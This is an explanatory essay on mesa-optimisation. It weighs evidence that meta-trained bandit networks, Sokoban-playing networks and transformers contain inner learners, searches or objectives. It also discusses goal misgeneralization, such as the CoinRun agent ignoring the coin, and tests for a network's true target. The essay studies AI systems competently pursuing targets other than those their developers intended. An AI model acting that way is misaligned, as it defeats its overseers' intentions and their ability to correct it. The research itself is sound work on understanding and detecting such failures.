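The experiments by Mikulik and colleagues support the claim about statistics. In the sample episodes they plot, networks trained on 20 steps still behave like the Bayes-optimal agent over 30 steps. We would expect this from a procedure for accumulating evidence, but it is harder to explain if the networks had memorised a response to each history. For comparison, the paper also includes agents with too little memory to play optimally.

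For the bandits, however, the Bayes-optimal agent in the comparison did not plan ahead during the episode either. Mikulik and colleagues calculated its Gittins indices beforehand. The agent looks up the index for each lever's record of wins and losses, then pulls the lever with the higher index. If both levers start out alike and either pay or don't, a table of 210 numbers covers every record a lever can have before the last of 20 pulls. A network could match this agent perfectly without looking ahead.

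The reviewer who found the result unsurprising also made this point: the best choice in a two-armed bandit is a smooth and simple function of the statistics. This isn't true of chess and Go, which is why programs for those games look ahead. The reviewer thought Mikulik and colleagues' networks couldn't look ahead as designed. Other networks can, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied one in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (2026). Their evidence that it looks ahead came from examining its internals rather than from watching it improve.

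### Scholl's replies

Scholl doubted that the result was so predictable, because it had surprised the DeepMind researchers. Most of them were neuroscientists by training, but nearly all had published on machine learning before. Shah admitted to being confused by this and accepted it as evidence that the result was less obvious to specialists than Shah had claimed. Scholl's point about the specialists is fair, but the argument that a good policy must depend on history can be sound even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

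Scholl next replied that the network behaved as though it were model-based. The two-step task helps to distinguish a model-free learner from one that plans ahead, and the researchers thought the network's results favoured planning. To Scholl, this sounded like a description of search.

This is better evidence than continued learning alone, because fewer simple policies would pass the test. Suppose, again only for illustration, that model-based choices have a probability of 0.95 with search and 0.6 without it. The probability of search then rises from 21% to 29%. The increase is modest because the task's fixed routes allow a shortcut in which training stores the right response to each room's recent rewards. Someone who thinks training was unlikely to find this shortcut would use a number below 0.6 and get a higher probability of search.

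Scholl also found it hard to imagine how the maze-solving network that Duan and colleagues trained could find its target quickly and reliably without searching for it. But "search" can mean either exploring a place or comparing possible routes before moving. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows the walls until it bumps into its charger searches only in the first sense. The maze network explored the maze, and its shorter second trips show that it remembered something about the target's location. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the second kind of search. The network may have done this internally, but the number of steps it took doesn't show that it did.

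Scholl then asked how Hubinger could dismiss the result when the 2019 paper had said that this line of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". The paper does say this, about the two papers from 2016. One of its footnotes is even more favourable to Scholl, because it cites Duan and colleagues' work as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms.

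But the closest existing thing to a mesa-optimiser may still not be one. Hubinger and colleagues also write that they expect mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They warn that it would be hard to tell whether a given model qualifies, because researchers can't easily interpret networks and have no precise general definition of an optimiser. In reply to Shah, Hubinger said that Duan and colleagues' network was a better example than the one in the 2018 paper. These statements are consistent if the 2019 remark was a ranking of research programmes. Hubinger and colleagues had already taken this kind of work into account, so another instance gave Hubinger little reason to update.

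Scholl's most interesting argument is about the brain. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to be a learning system, and the prefrontal cortex searches, then the brain, the one highly capable general learner we know of, became one through a learning process that produced a second learner, which searches. If today's networks differ from the brain mainly in scale, larger ones may also come to contain a learner that searches. The argument doesn't require the bandit networks to contain any search.

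This argument has some force when applied to future systems. People can compare plans before acting, and that should carry some weight in predicting what capable AI systems will do. But the argument relies on a single example and on a theory of the brain that Byrnes disputes. Most of its support comes from human planning, so the fact that a small network improves with frozen weights adds very little.

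Scholl, by then confused about how people used the word "search", joked about being a "search panpsychist" who sees it everywhere. Shah answered that, on such a broad view, any generally intelligent policy produced by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, because anything generally intelligent can learn quickly. The probability of mesa-optimisation was then close to 1 before DeepMind ran the experiment, and no result could raise it much. On a narrower view of search, the continued learning in the experiment is only very weak evidence that the policy searches.

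### Search and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 work on mesa-optimisers, divides the cases differently, by separating two things that people call optimisation. In selection, which he later called search, a process tries many options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it found. Trying one option doesn't spoil the others, and only the final output matters. In control, a system gets one path through the world, and every action on it counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course, but it can't fly ten routes and keep the best.

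Controllers vary widely in sophistication. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and corrects the difference. A plant does something similar with many more sensors and responses, and may have no explicit target. A guided missile might keep a simple model of where its target is and still steer by formula. A chess program controls its side of a game in which it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by searching. Demski notes that putting search inside a controller is the best way we know to make a very powerful one.

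On this account, a bandit is a control problem because the player receives the payout from each pull, so experimenting can lower the total. This is true even though both levers stay available and pulling one doesn't change the other. The classification doesn't specify how the player chooses. With two pulls left, one player might search by calculating the expected total for each lever and choosing the larger, while another pulls the same lever without searching, by following a stored instruction to try the unfamiliar one first.

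Demski took Wichers to be saying that nobody had shown search in the DeepMind network, and agreed that a controller without search sounds less worrying. But he thought the network might be an exception, because a reinforcement learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and come up with clever behaviour, which a thermostat can't do. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that parts that only do control might be combined into a good approximation to search. If so, finding no search in a network would be only a weak reason to worry less.

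This is a good argument for taking capable controllers seriously, and it makes the presence of search less important for safety than the 2019 definition suggests. But it doesn't show that the bandit networks have an objective. A controller can be adaptable because it represents a goal and works out how to reach it, or because training gave it suitable responses to a wide range of histories.

### From a rainy day to a learning algorithm

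Demski used a weather example to show how the line between prediction and learning can blur. In it, a system with frozen weights predicts whether tomorrow will be rainy or sunny.

1. Rainy days always come in pairs. The system knows this and expects a second rainy day after the first.
2. Rainy spells can last longer, and rain is more likely after rain. One rainy day now improves the system's predictions for wet weather, which looks a little like learning from a single example.
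3. The longer a rainy spell has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. The predictions keep improving as the system sees more rain.
4. The patterns themselves change. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long spells are more likely to end, and sometimes a sequence such as rain, rain, sun repeats. To predict well, the system has to work out which pattern holds at the moment.

By the fourth stage, the system resembles a general-purpose learner, but it may be only a very good model of the weather, with no second model or agent inside it. Demski thought that at some level of complexity it might be easier to learn a general way of adapting than to learn every pattern separately, and that this might count as mesa-optimisation.

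A variation on the third stage shows how hard it can be to say when learning begins. Suppose that after $k$ rainy days in the first $n$ days of a season, the chance of rain the next day is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

A system that knows this rule predicts rain with probability 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one rainy day and 3/4 after two. Suppose instead that each season has its own fixed chance of rain, $p$, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A Bayesian system that estimates $p$ as the season goes on makes exactly the same predictions.

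The weather is the same too. In the first world, the sequence rain, rain, sun has probability

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12},$$

and in the second it has probability

$$\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{12}.$$

The two worlds agree in this way on every possible sequence. No one could therefore tell from any record of the weather or the predictions whether the system knows a fact about the weather, as we would naturally say in the first world, or learns this season's chance of rain, as we would say in the second.

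Demski also considered a more modest description, which he called "task location", in which a frozen network identifies which of many familiar tasks it is facing. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, already knows how to do arithmetic and uses the examples in its prompt only to recognise that arithmetic is the task. Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for systems that have learned a general-purpose way to learn, but said he had no idea whether the DeepMind networks qualified.

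Vaniver thought that bandits were definitely cases of task location, and for the simplest bandits this seems right. If one lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the network only has to identify the better lever. The eleven-lever task likewise only requires identifying one lever out of ten. The networks' mistakes also fit this description. Networks trained on levers whose probabilities summed to one did worse on independent levers, as we would expect if they were matching each new task to the closest bandit from training. The reviewer who discussed lookahead similarly thought that this kind of training probably just gives the network a better prior, meaning a more accurate initial estimate of which tasks it will face.

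Location can still be hard and involve a lot of learning in the everyday sense. Finding one possibility among a trillion takes more evidence than finding one among ten, and a system that covers enough possibilities will look like a general learner. Shah therefore leaned towards seeing the difference between location and learning as one of degree, like that between warm and hot water. Shah pointed out that even human reasoning could formally count as a very good model conditioning on its observations.

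Demski originally called DeepMind's result significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common in existing machine learning, but later revised this to a small amount of evidence. He was still considerably more worried about inner alignment than before. He had thought of mesa-optimisation as a rare and sudden event. If it instead comes in degrees, he saw no reason to expect AI systems to stop developing more of it. Shah thought this was reasonable and wondered how anyone could have seen it differently.

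These two changes are consistent, because the first concerns what one experiment shows and the second came from thinking through the possibilities. Someone can reasonably become more worried after reading about the DeepMind networks while accepting that the networks were almost as likely to behave this way without search. The extra worry then depends on a forecast about more capable systems, which needs its own support.

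### From learning to an objective

Continued improvement shows that the policy depends on its history, since a policy that ignores the past can't produce a rising average. We can also infer a learning procedure, if that means a process that gathers evidence and uses it to choose better. This inference is stronger the longer the improvement lasts and the more closely the network's choices follow the evidence.

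Continued improvement doesn't show that the network is searching, because a few stored counts and a fixed rule can produce the same improvement. Nor does it show that the network has an objective. The most obvious candidate for an objective is the critic, the part of the network's output that estimates future reward. But the critic scores the situation the network is in, not the actions available to it, and in the usual set-up the frozen network doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions. In the simulation with altered dopamine signals, the actor did receive prediction errors that depended on the critic. Those errors also depended on the reward that had just arrived, so the critic wasn't a standard that worked independently of outside reward.

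Even if someone found search in one of these networks, its objective might not be the kind that worries alignment researchers. A network could search for the explanation that best fits its observations, much as Li and colleagues' robots adjust their beliefs about a door. It would then have a standard for ranking explanations but none for ranking outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

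Demski's later post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* explains why search may not be necessary. A system that doesn't search can still keep what it knows about its goal separate from what it knows about the world, and combine the two to make a plan. Suppose a machine has to stop as close as possible to a point $g$ on a track. It can set its destination to $x = g$ without comparing any other positions, and if someone changes $g$, it will go to the new point. A bandit network could conceivably work similarly, with a preference for reward that is separate from its knowledge of the levers. Its score would rise over a hundred pulls with or without such a preference.

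## Tests that look for the objective itself

A network can keep improving after researchers freeze its weights, whether or not it has an objective. To tell the two kinds of network apart, an experimenter has to change something that only one kind would respond to.

A room has a red box on the left and a blue box on the right. During training, opening the red box gives a reward of 1, which the agent receives as an input. Three agents all learn to open the red box. A reward tracker returns to whichever box was recently followed by a high reward input. A red-seeker represents the red box as its target and works out how to reach it. A left-turner turns left at the door. An experimenter freezes their weights and makes one change at a time. The table shows which box each agent should end up opening after each change.

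| Change | Reward tracker | Red-seeker | Left-turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying for red, but alter the input so that only blue seems to pay | Blue, once it has tried it | Red | Red |
| Pay only for blue, and report this accurately | Blue, once it has tried it | Red | Red |
| Pay only for blue, but go on reporting a 1 for red | Red | Red | Red |
| Swap the boxes and keep paying for red | Red, perhaps after some mistakes | Red | Blue |
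| Overwrite the target inside the network with "blue" | No such target to overwrite | Blue | No such target to overwrite |

The frozen bandit network whose prediction errors Wang and Kurth-Nelson altered behaved like the reward tracker, since its choices followed the altered input.

A player who keeps a running score of wins and losses and a planner whose target is a high number on its reward input are both reward trackers. They could give the same results in the first four rows. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to find the planner's target and change it.

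### Competent agents with the wrong target

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

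Agents in mazes behaved similarly. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102), so its target depended more on colour than on shape.

In another game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

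The CoinRun agent may represent the end of the level as a target, or it may just have a habit of moving right. The networks had no memory, so they couldn't learn during a level. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, but it does show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong target without containing an inner learner.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent's critic revealed the agent's real target. They gave the critic images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. In all 114 cases, the agent went through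 the wall and kept moving right. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong targets, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

More varied training often fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it.

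*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 10 in that level, which lowers its average by at most 0.01, so training on the average may never correct it. Training that minimises the worst expected regret (here, the reward an agent misses in a level) would focus on that level. The paper proves that a policy that achieves this minimum cannot misgeneralise in the same way. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training but didn't always find such a policy.

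*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, is more relevant to the dispute between Scholl and Byrnes. It reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels, with no information about reward, learned to go for the coin, while a standard agent went past it. If an agent's target can improve after reward stops, continued learning doesn't imply that the agent has settled on a target of its own.

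### Editing a target or a plan

The test in the last row of the table requires finding the target inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) comes close to this. The researchers identified 11 channels, or sheets of activations laid out like the maze, that seemed to track where the cheese was. They raised the activation at a chosen square and scored how likely the network was to take the path there, adjusting the score to make different paths comparable. Averaged over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

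This is good evidence that the network represented a target and that the representation affected its route. But the edit may have changed only the network's information about where the cheese was. If a red-seeker has wrong information that places the red box on the right, it will go right, but its target will still be the red box.

The most detailed work on plans concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. These studies usually use a network called DRC, which has LSTM units arranged in a grid that matches the board and runs three rounds of computation before every move. Researchers train it with model-free reinforcement learning and give it no planning procedure. With its weights frozen, it solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before it moves.

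In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes to drop a route that was blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait.

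They then edited the plans. They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in the other 200 a route for a box. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random patterns.

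| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans affected what the agent did. However, the agent still put every box on a target in the successful cases, so Bush and colleagues had changed its plan but not its goal.

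Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of this test on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. In most cases, once they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed that.

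We would expect this recovery if the network judged plans by a standard that survived the edit. But Taufeeque and colleagues had changed only one square at a time, and they thought traces of the old plan on other squares might explain some of the network's behaviour. They also looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing several plans and choosing the best.

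### From a plan to an objective

A year later, several of the same researchers changed their answer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan from individual channels, without probes. For example, a "box moves right" channel is active at the squares where the network will push a box to the right. When they wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the box and agent channels changed the next action to the one the researchers had chosen in 88.1% of cases.

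They could also follow how the weights build a plan:

1. The network marks short path fragments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each fragment a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They mostly continue in a straight line and turn when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along a path and erase it, which leaves room for another.
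4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The network Taufeeque and colleagues studied considers several candidate paths at once, then keeps one and discards the rest. This is much closer to the search in Hubinger and colleagues' definition than anything researchers have found in the bandit networks. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the activations work somewhat like a value function, since targets strengthen the moves that lead to them and obstacles weaken the moves that lead nowhere. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that its learned values differ from the training reward.

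The reward depends on path length, but the path channels don't record it. In training, each step subtracts 0.1, placing a box on a target adds 1, and finishing the level adds another 10. If one box remains, a 6-step route yields $11 - 0.6 = 10.4$ and a 10-step route yields $11 - 1.0 = 10.0$, so a value function that matched the reward would give the short route a higher number. The network usually takes the short route because that path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

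The network contains more than a plan, because its activations select between paths as well as storing them. But part of the apparent preference is due to timing, and it's debatable whether an objective that exists partly in the speed of a process is "explicitly represented", as the 2019 definition requires. The scored edits also changed moves rather than targets. A more direct test would be to make the network treat an ordinary square as a target and see whether it plans to push a box there. This test could start with the eight channels that mostly track targets.

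The Sokoban network is also a different kind of system from the ones that alarmed Scholl. It receives a picture of the board but no reward input, so a change in reward could not affect it while its weights are frozen. It improves its plan by computing for longer, but the rules and the goal are the same in every level, so it has no new task to learn. The bandit networks do learn new tasks, but nobody has shown that they search, and finding search in the Sokoban network doesn't show it either.

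All these edits risk pushing activations outside their natural range and triggering pathways that the network doesn't normally use, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns. The behaviour may then seem to confirm the researchers' theory for the wrong reason. Even a random edit can sometimes produce the expected result. The random patterns in Bush and colleagues' control succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, and the rate varied greatly from one pattern to the next. As a further safeguard, Taufeeque and colleagues could check their 2025 account against the network's weights.

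Researchers have begun to look for goals in language models in the same way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes of a model navigating a grid recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal's. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identifies components that encode the model's next sub-goal several words or word fragments before the model starts on it. Such a sub-goal is more like the next step of a plan than a final objective.

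### An inner loss in a transformer

There is one kind of network in which researchers can write down an inner objective exactly. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. A program generated each sequence from a hidden rule, in the simplest case $s_{t+1} = W^* s_t$ plus some noise, and drew a new $W^*$ every time. As in the bandit training, the network had to work out the hidden part for itself. The researchers' hypothesis, which *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) had already put forward, was that the transformer does this by reducing an inner loss:

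$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\rVert^2.$$

$\Phi$ is the current guess at the rule, and the loss measures how badly that guess would have predicted the sequence so far.

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is double the one before. At $\Phi = 0$, the slope of the loss is $-(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = -10$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves $\Phi$ to 1, so the prediction for the next number is $1 \times 4 = 4$. A second step moves $\Phi$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. Further steps bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 8.

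A simplified attention layer can get the result of one step without ever writing down $\Phi$. It multiplies each earlier number by the latest one, uses the product to weight the number that came next, and adds up the results:

$$0.1 \times \left[(1 \times 4) \times 2 + (2 \times 4) \times 4\right] = 4.$$

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind, its weights took on almost exactly the pattern that performs this calculation. They could match the layer's outputs perfectly if they also fitted the step size and the starting guess. The evidence is less direct for deeper and more realistic transformers. As sequences got longer, a 7-layer transformer's errors fell almost exactly as they would after seven steps of an improved gradient method. Probes also found the intermediate quantities that method would need.

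Critics doubt how far this extends. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that showing that some weights can simulate gradient descent does not show that ordinary pretraining produces them, and that earlier work made assumptions that are hard to justify for real models. The 2023 experiments by von Oswald and colleagues answer part of this objection, since the weights came from training on prediction alone, but the data were artificial, and they call their system a toy model. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained transformer does something else.

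It's also unclear whether one step counts as search, because the layer never calculates the loss or compares two values of $\Phi$. A defender could reply that the outer learner also follows a slope without comparing many sets of weights, and people still call that optimisation. This reply is stronger for networks that take several steps.

If these transformers are optimisers, they fit much of the argument for a mesa-optimiser well, since they keep learning with frozen weights, receive no reward, and reduce a loss that nobody programmed into them. But the loss ranks guesses about the sequence, not outcomes, much like the prediction error that guided Li and colleagues' robots. Taufeeque and colleagues object to the comparison with agents for much the same reason, and these transformers give alignment researchers little extra reason to worry about a system pursuing its own ends.

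### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on the idea of changing the world and watching the response. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

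Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now let an experimenter move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, or change the ice so that $p = 0.25$. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches is an agent, and a mouse that goes right regardless is not.

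The method can also identify the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, wherever the mouse goes. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy, once frozen, generally does not adapt in this way. It would behave differently only if someone retrained it, so they count the training process as the agent. They treat a thermostat similarly, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

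A frozen inner learner looks like an exception. Suppose researchers train a network on many versions of the mouse's problem, half of which favour each side, and it learns to track the odds. Each success on the right multiplies the odds that right is better by $0.7/0.3 = 7/3$, and each failure divides them by the same amount. After seven successes and three failures, the odds are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1. The experimenter now moves the cheese. Going right succeeds only 30% of the time, so failures outnumber successes by 0.4 per attempt on average, and the odds are back to even after about ten attempts. The network then starts going left, and no weight has changed. (If the cheese had sometimes moved during training, a good network would switch sooner.)

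Whether this counts as a new policy depends on how we describe it. If we treat each attempt as a separate decision, the network has adapted, because it used to go right and now goes left. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to find out about a change through repeated trials, which favours this description. If we treat the whole series as one decision, the network has followed the same rule for choosing actions from its history throughout, and only retraining could change that rule. Shah's view of the bandit networks as policies that respond to what they observe is close to the second description.

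A change in what people value gives a clearer answer. Suppose the developers change the payoff to favour avoiding the cheese, while the network still receives a 1 whenever it gets some. The network will keep finding cheese, and will even adapt to new ice to do so. The running network adapts how it gets the 1, but only the training process can adapt to the new payoff. This is a reason for concern about frozen inner learners, whether or not they search. A player with a running score would behave the same way, so passing Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't make a system a mesa-optimiser.

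### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for how strongly a system is directed towards a goal the researcher supplies. For each achievable level of success at that goal, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it. The score depends on how well the best of these policies predicts what the system does.

Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on either side equally often. The most random policies go towards the cheese with some probability $x$, the same on both sides. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, $x = 1$ predicts every choice, which is 1 bit better than a coin toss. A mouse that always goes right heads towards the cheese half the time, so the best prediction is $x = 1/2$, no better than a coin toss. If the cheese were always on the right, both mice would behave identically and no score could separate them. For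 the same reason, nobody noticed the CoinRun agent's wrong target until the coin moved. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the full 1 bit, since $x = 0$ predicts every choice. A high score therefore means that the goal helps to explain the behaviour, but the system may be avoiding the goal rather than pursuing it.

Langosco and colleagues used an older measure to estimate the probability that a path came from an agent with one of several possible goals, rather than from a device with a fixed response to each situation. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

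*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from mechanisms. The criticism has some force against both measures, because the researcher chooses which goals to consider, and a different list could give a different score. It has less force against a plain intervention. An experimenter can separate a frozen network's reward input from the actual payoff and test which one its choices follow, and people with different ideas about goals can check the result and agree on it.

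## Where the line between the two descriptions is drawn

Byrnes, who proposed the label "steered subsystem", assumes neither that it excludes the label "mesa-optimiser" nor that one of the two must apply. The last step of the argument needs both assumptions. That step is the inference that if an experimenter found an internal objective in a network that keeps learning with frozen weights, the network would be a mesa-optimiser and not a steered subsystem.

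*Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* compares two ways in which people might build highly capable AI. In the first, which Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, an outer layer searches over possible algorithms. In the second, an outer layer steers an inner algorithm as it runs. Byrnes's comparison comes to this:

| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer layer does | Runs the inner layer for a set number of steps, scores it, then edits it | Watches the inner layer as it runs and sends it rewards or other signals |
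| What the inner layer is | Whatever algorithm the search discovers | A known algorithm that people wrote, which learns, models the world, plans and acts |
| Whether people can understand it without special tools | Never | At first, but less and less as it learns |
| What its objective is | It may have none; if it has one, people don't know what it is | It forms goals from the signals, but people don't know which goals it has at a given time |
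| Number of training episodes | Presumably millions | One, or several while the programmers fix bugs |
| Whether it existed in 2020 | Not really | Not that Byrnes knew of |

Byrnes adds that these are not the only possibilities and that a system can fit both descriptions. The human brain fits both because evolution searched for the algorithm that the whole brain runs, and other parts of the brain steer the neocortex.

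DeepMind's bandit networks fit partly in each column. Their inner procedure emerged over thousands of training episodes, as in the left-hand column. But they also receive a reward after every action, even when their weights are fixed, which looks more like the right-hand column. Several differences that occur together in Byrnes's two scenarios can occur separately in other systems.

### Four ways to draw the line

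Byrnes distinguishes the two mainly by origin. Programmers write a steered optimiser's inner algorithm, whereas a base optimiser finds a mesa-optimiser. This distinction is clear at the extremes, but many systems are mixtures. In NoRML, a method that adapts robots without new rewards, programmers wrote the rule for updating the policy and training found the scores that the rule uses, so each designed part of the inner learner.

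Scholl distinguished the two by dependence, meaning whether the learner still needs an outside signal. The examples are the reverse of what this criterion predicts. Byrnes's hermit counts as steered but can write for years without any reward, while a frozen bandit network, supposedly the independent learner, performs at chance without its reward input.

Hubinger and colleagues draw the line by internal structure, in particular search. Hubinger explained on AXRP that if a model searches a large space of options for those that meet some criterion, that criterion largely determines what the model does. The criterion has become "an objective of sorts", so it needs to be one that people like. Hubinger also expects training to find search, because it is fairly simple and generalises well.

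Search matters for this reason, but it doesn't separate mesa-optimisers from steered optimisers. Byrnes also uses "optimiser" for an algorithm that plans by searching over possible actions, and applies the word to both columns of his table. He allows an optimiser to act for other reasons sometimes and to have inconsistent goals, as people do. A bandit network that only keeps counts and follows a fixed rule would be neither a mesa-optimiser nor a steered optimiser on these definitions. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski declined to restrict the word "optimisation" to search. On his broader usage, such a network could be an optimiser, but not a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense.

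The two terms also differ in scope. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the entire learned algorithm. Hubinger has explained that "inner optimiser" led readers to imagine several optimisers emerging as subsystems of a network, and that "mesa-optimiser" caused this confusion much less often. "Steered optimiser" refers to one layer of a larger system, which is steered by a separate layer. Someone can accept both descriptions of the brain without contradiction, because the mesa-optimiser is the whole brain, including the brainstem, and the steered optimiser is roughly the neocortex.

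The label for the same robot can even depend on where an observer draws the boundary. Orsula and colleagues gave their space robots a frozen reward predictor, which went on training the policy after the real rewards had stopped. If the boundary encloses only the policy, a signal from outside is steering the policy. If it also encloses the predictor, the system has its own standard and receives no reward from outside.

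### Origin and dependence vary separately

The next table sorts some examples by origin and dependence. The rows show whether the outer layer found the inner algorithm or something else supplied it. The columns show where the learner gets its reward, or whatever it uses to score outcomes, while it runs.

| | Reward comes from outside the learner | The standard is inside the learner |
|---|---|---|
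| The outer layer found the algorithm by search | The frozen bandit network | The brain, with evolution as the outer layer |
| Something else supplied the algorithm | A hand-written online learner; the cortex, with the brainstem as the outer layer | A hand-written chess program with a fixed scoring rule |

An online learner is a program that keeps learning from each new piece of data while people use it. If its programmers send it rewards, it is much like the learner in Byrnes's proposal. The chess program, which fills the last cell, doesn't have to be rewarded for winning because its scoring rule is in its code.

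The brain and the cortex are in different cells of the table because each entry compares a learner with a particular outer layer. Evolution found the brain's algorithm, but it sends no reward to a living animal. The animal's brain computes its own rewards from what it senses. The brainstem does send signals to the cortex, but in Byrnes's view the genome had already supplied the cortex's learning algorithm, much as a programmer would. If Wang and Kurth-Nelson are right that dopamine trains a second learning algorithm in the cortex, that second algorithm belongs in the top left cell with the bandit network.

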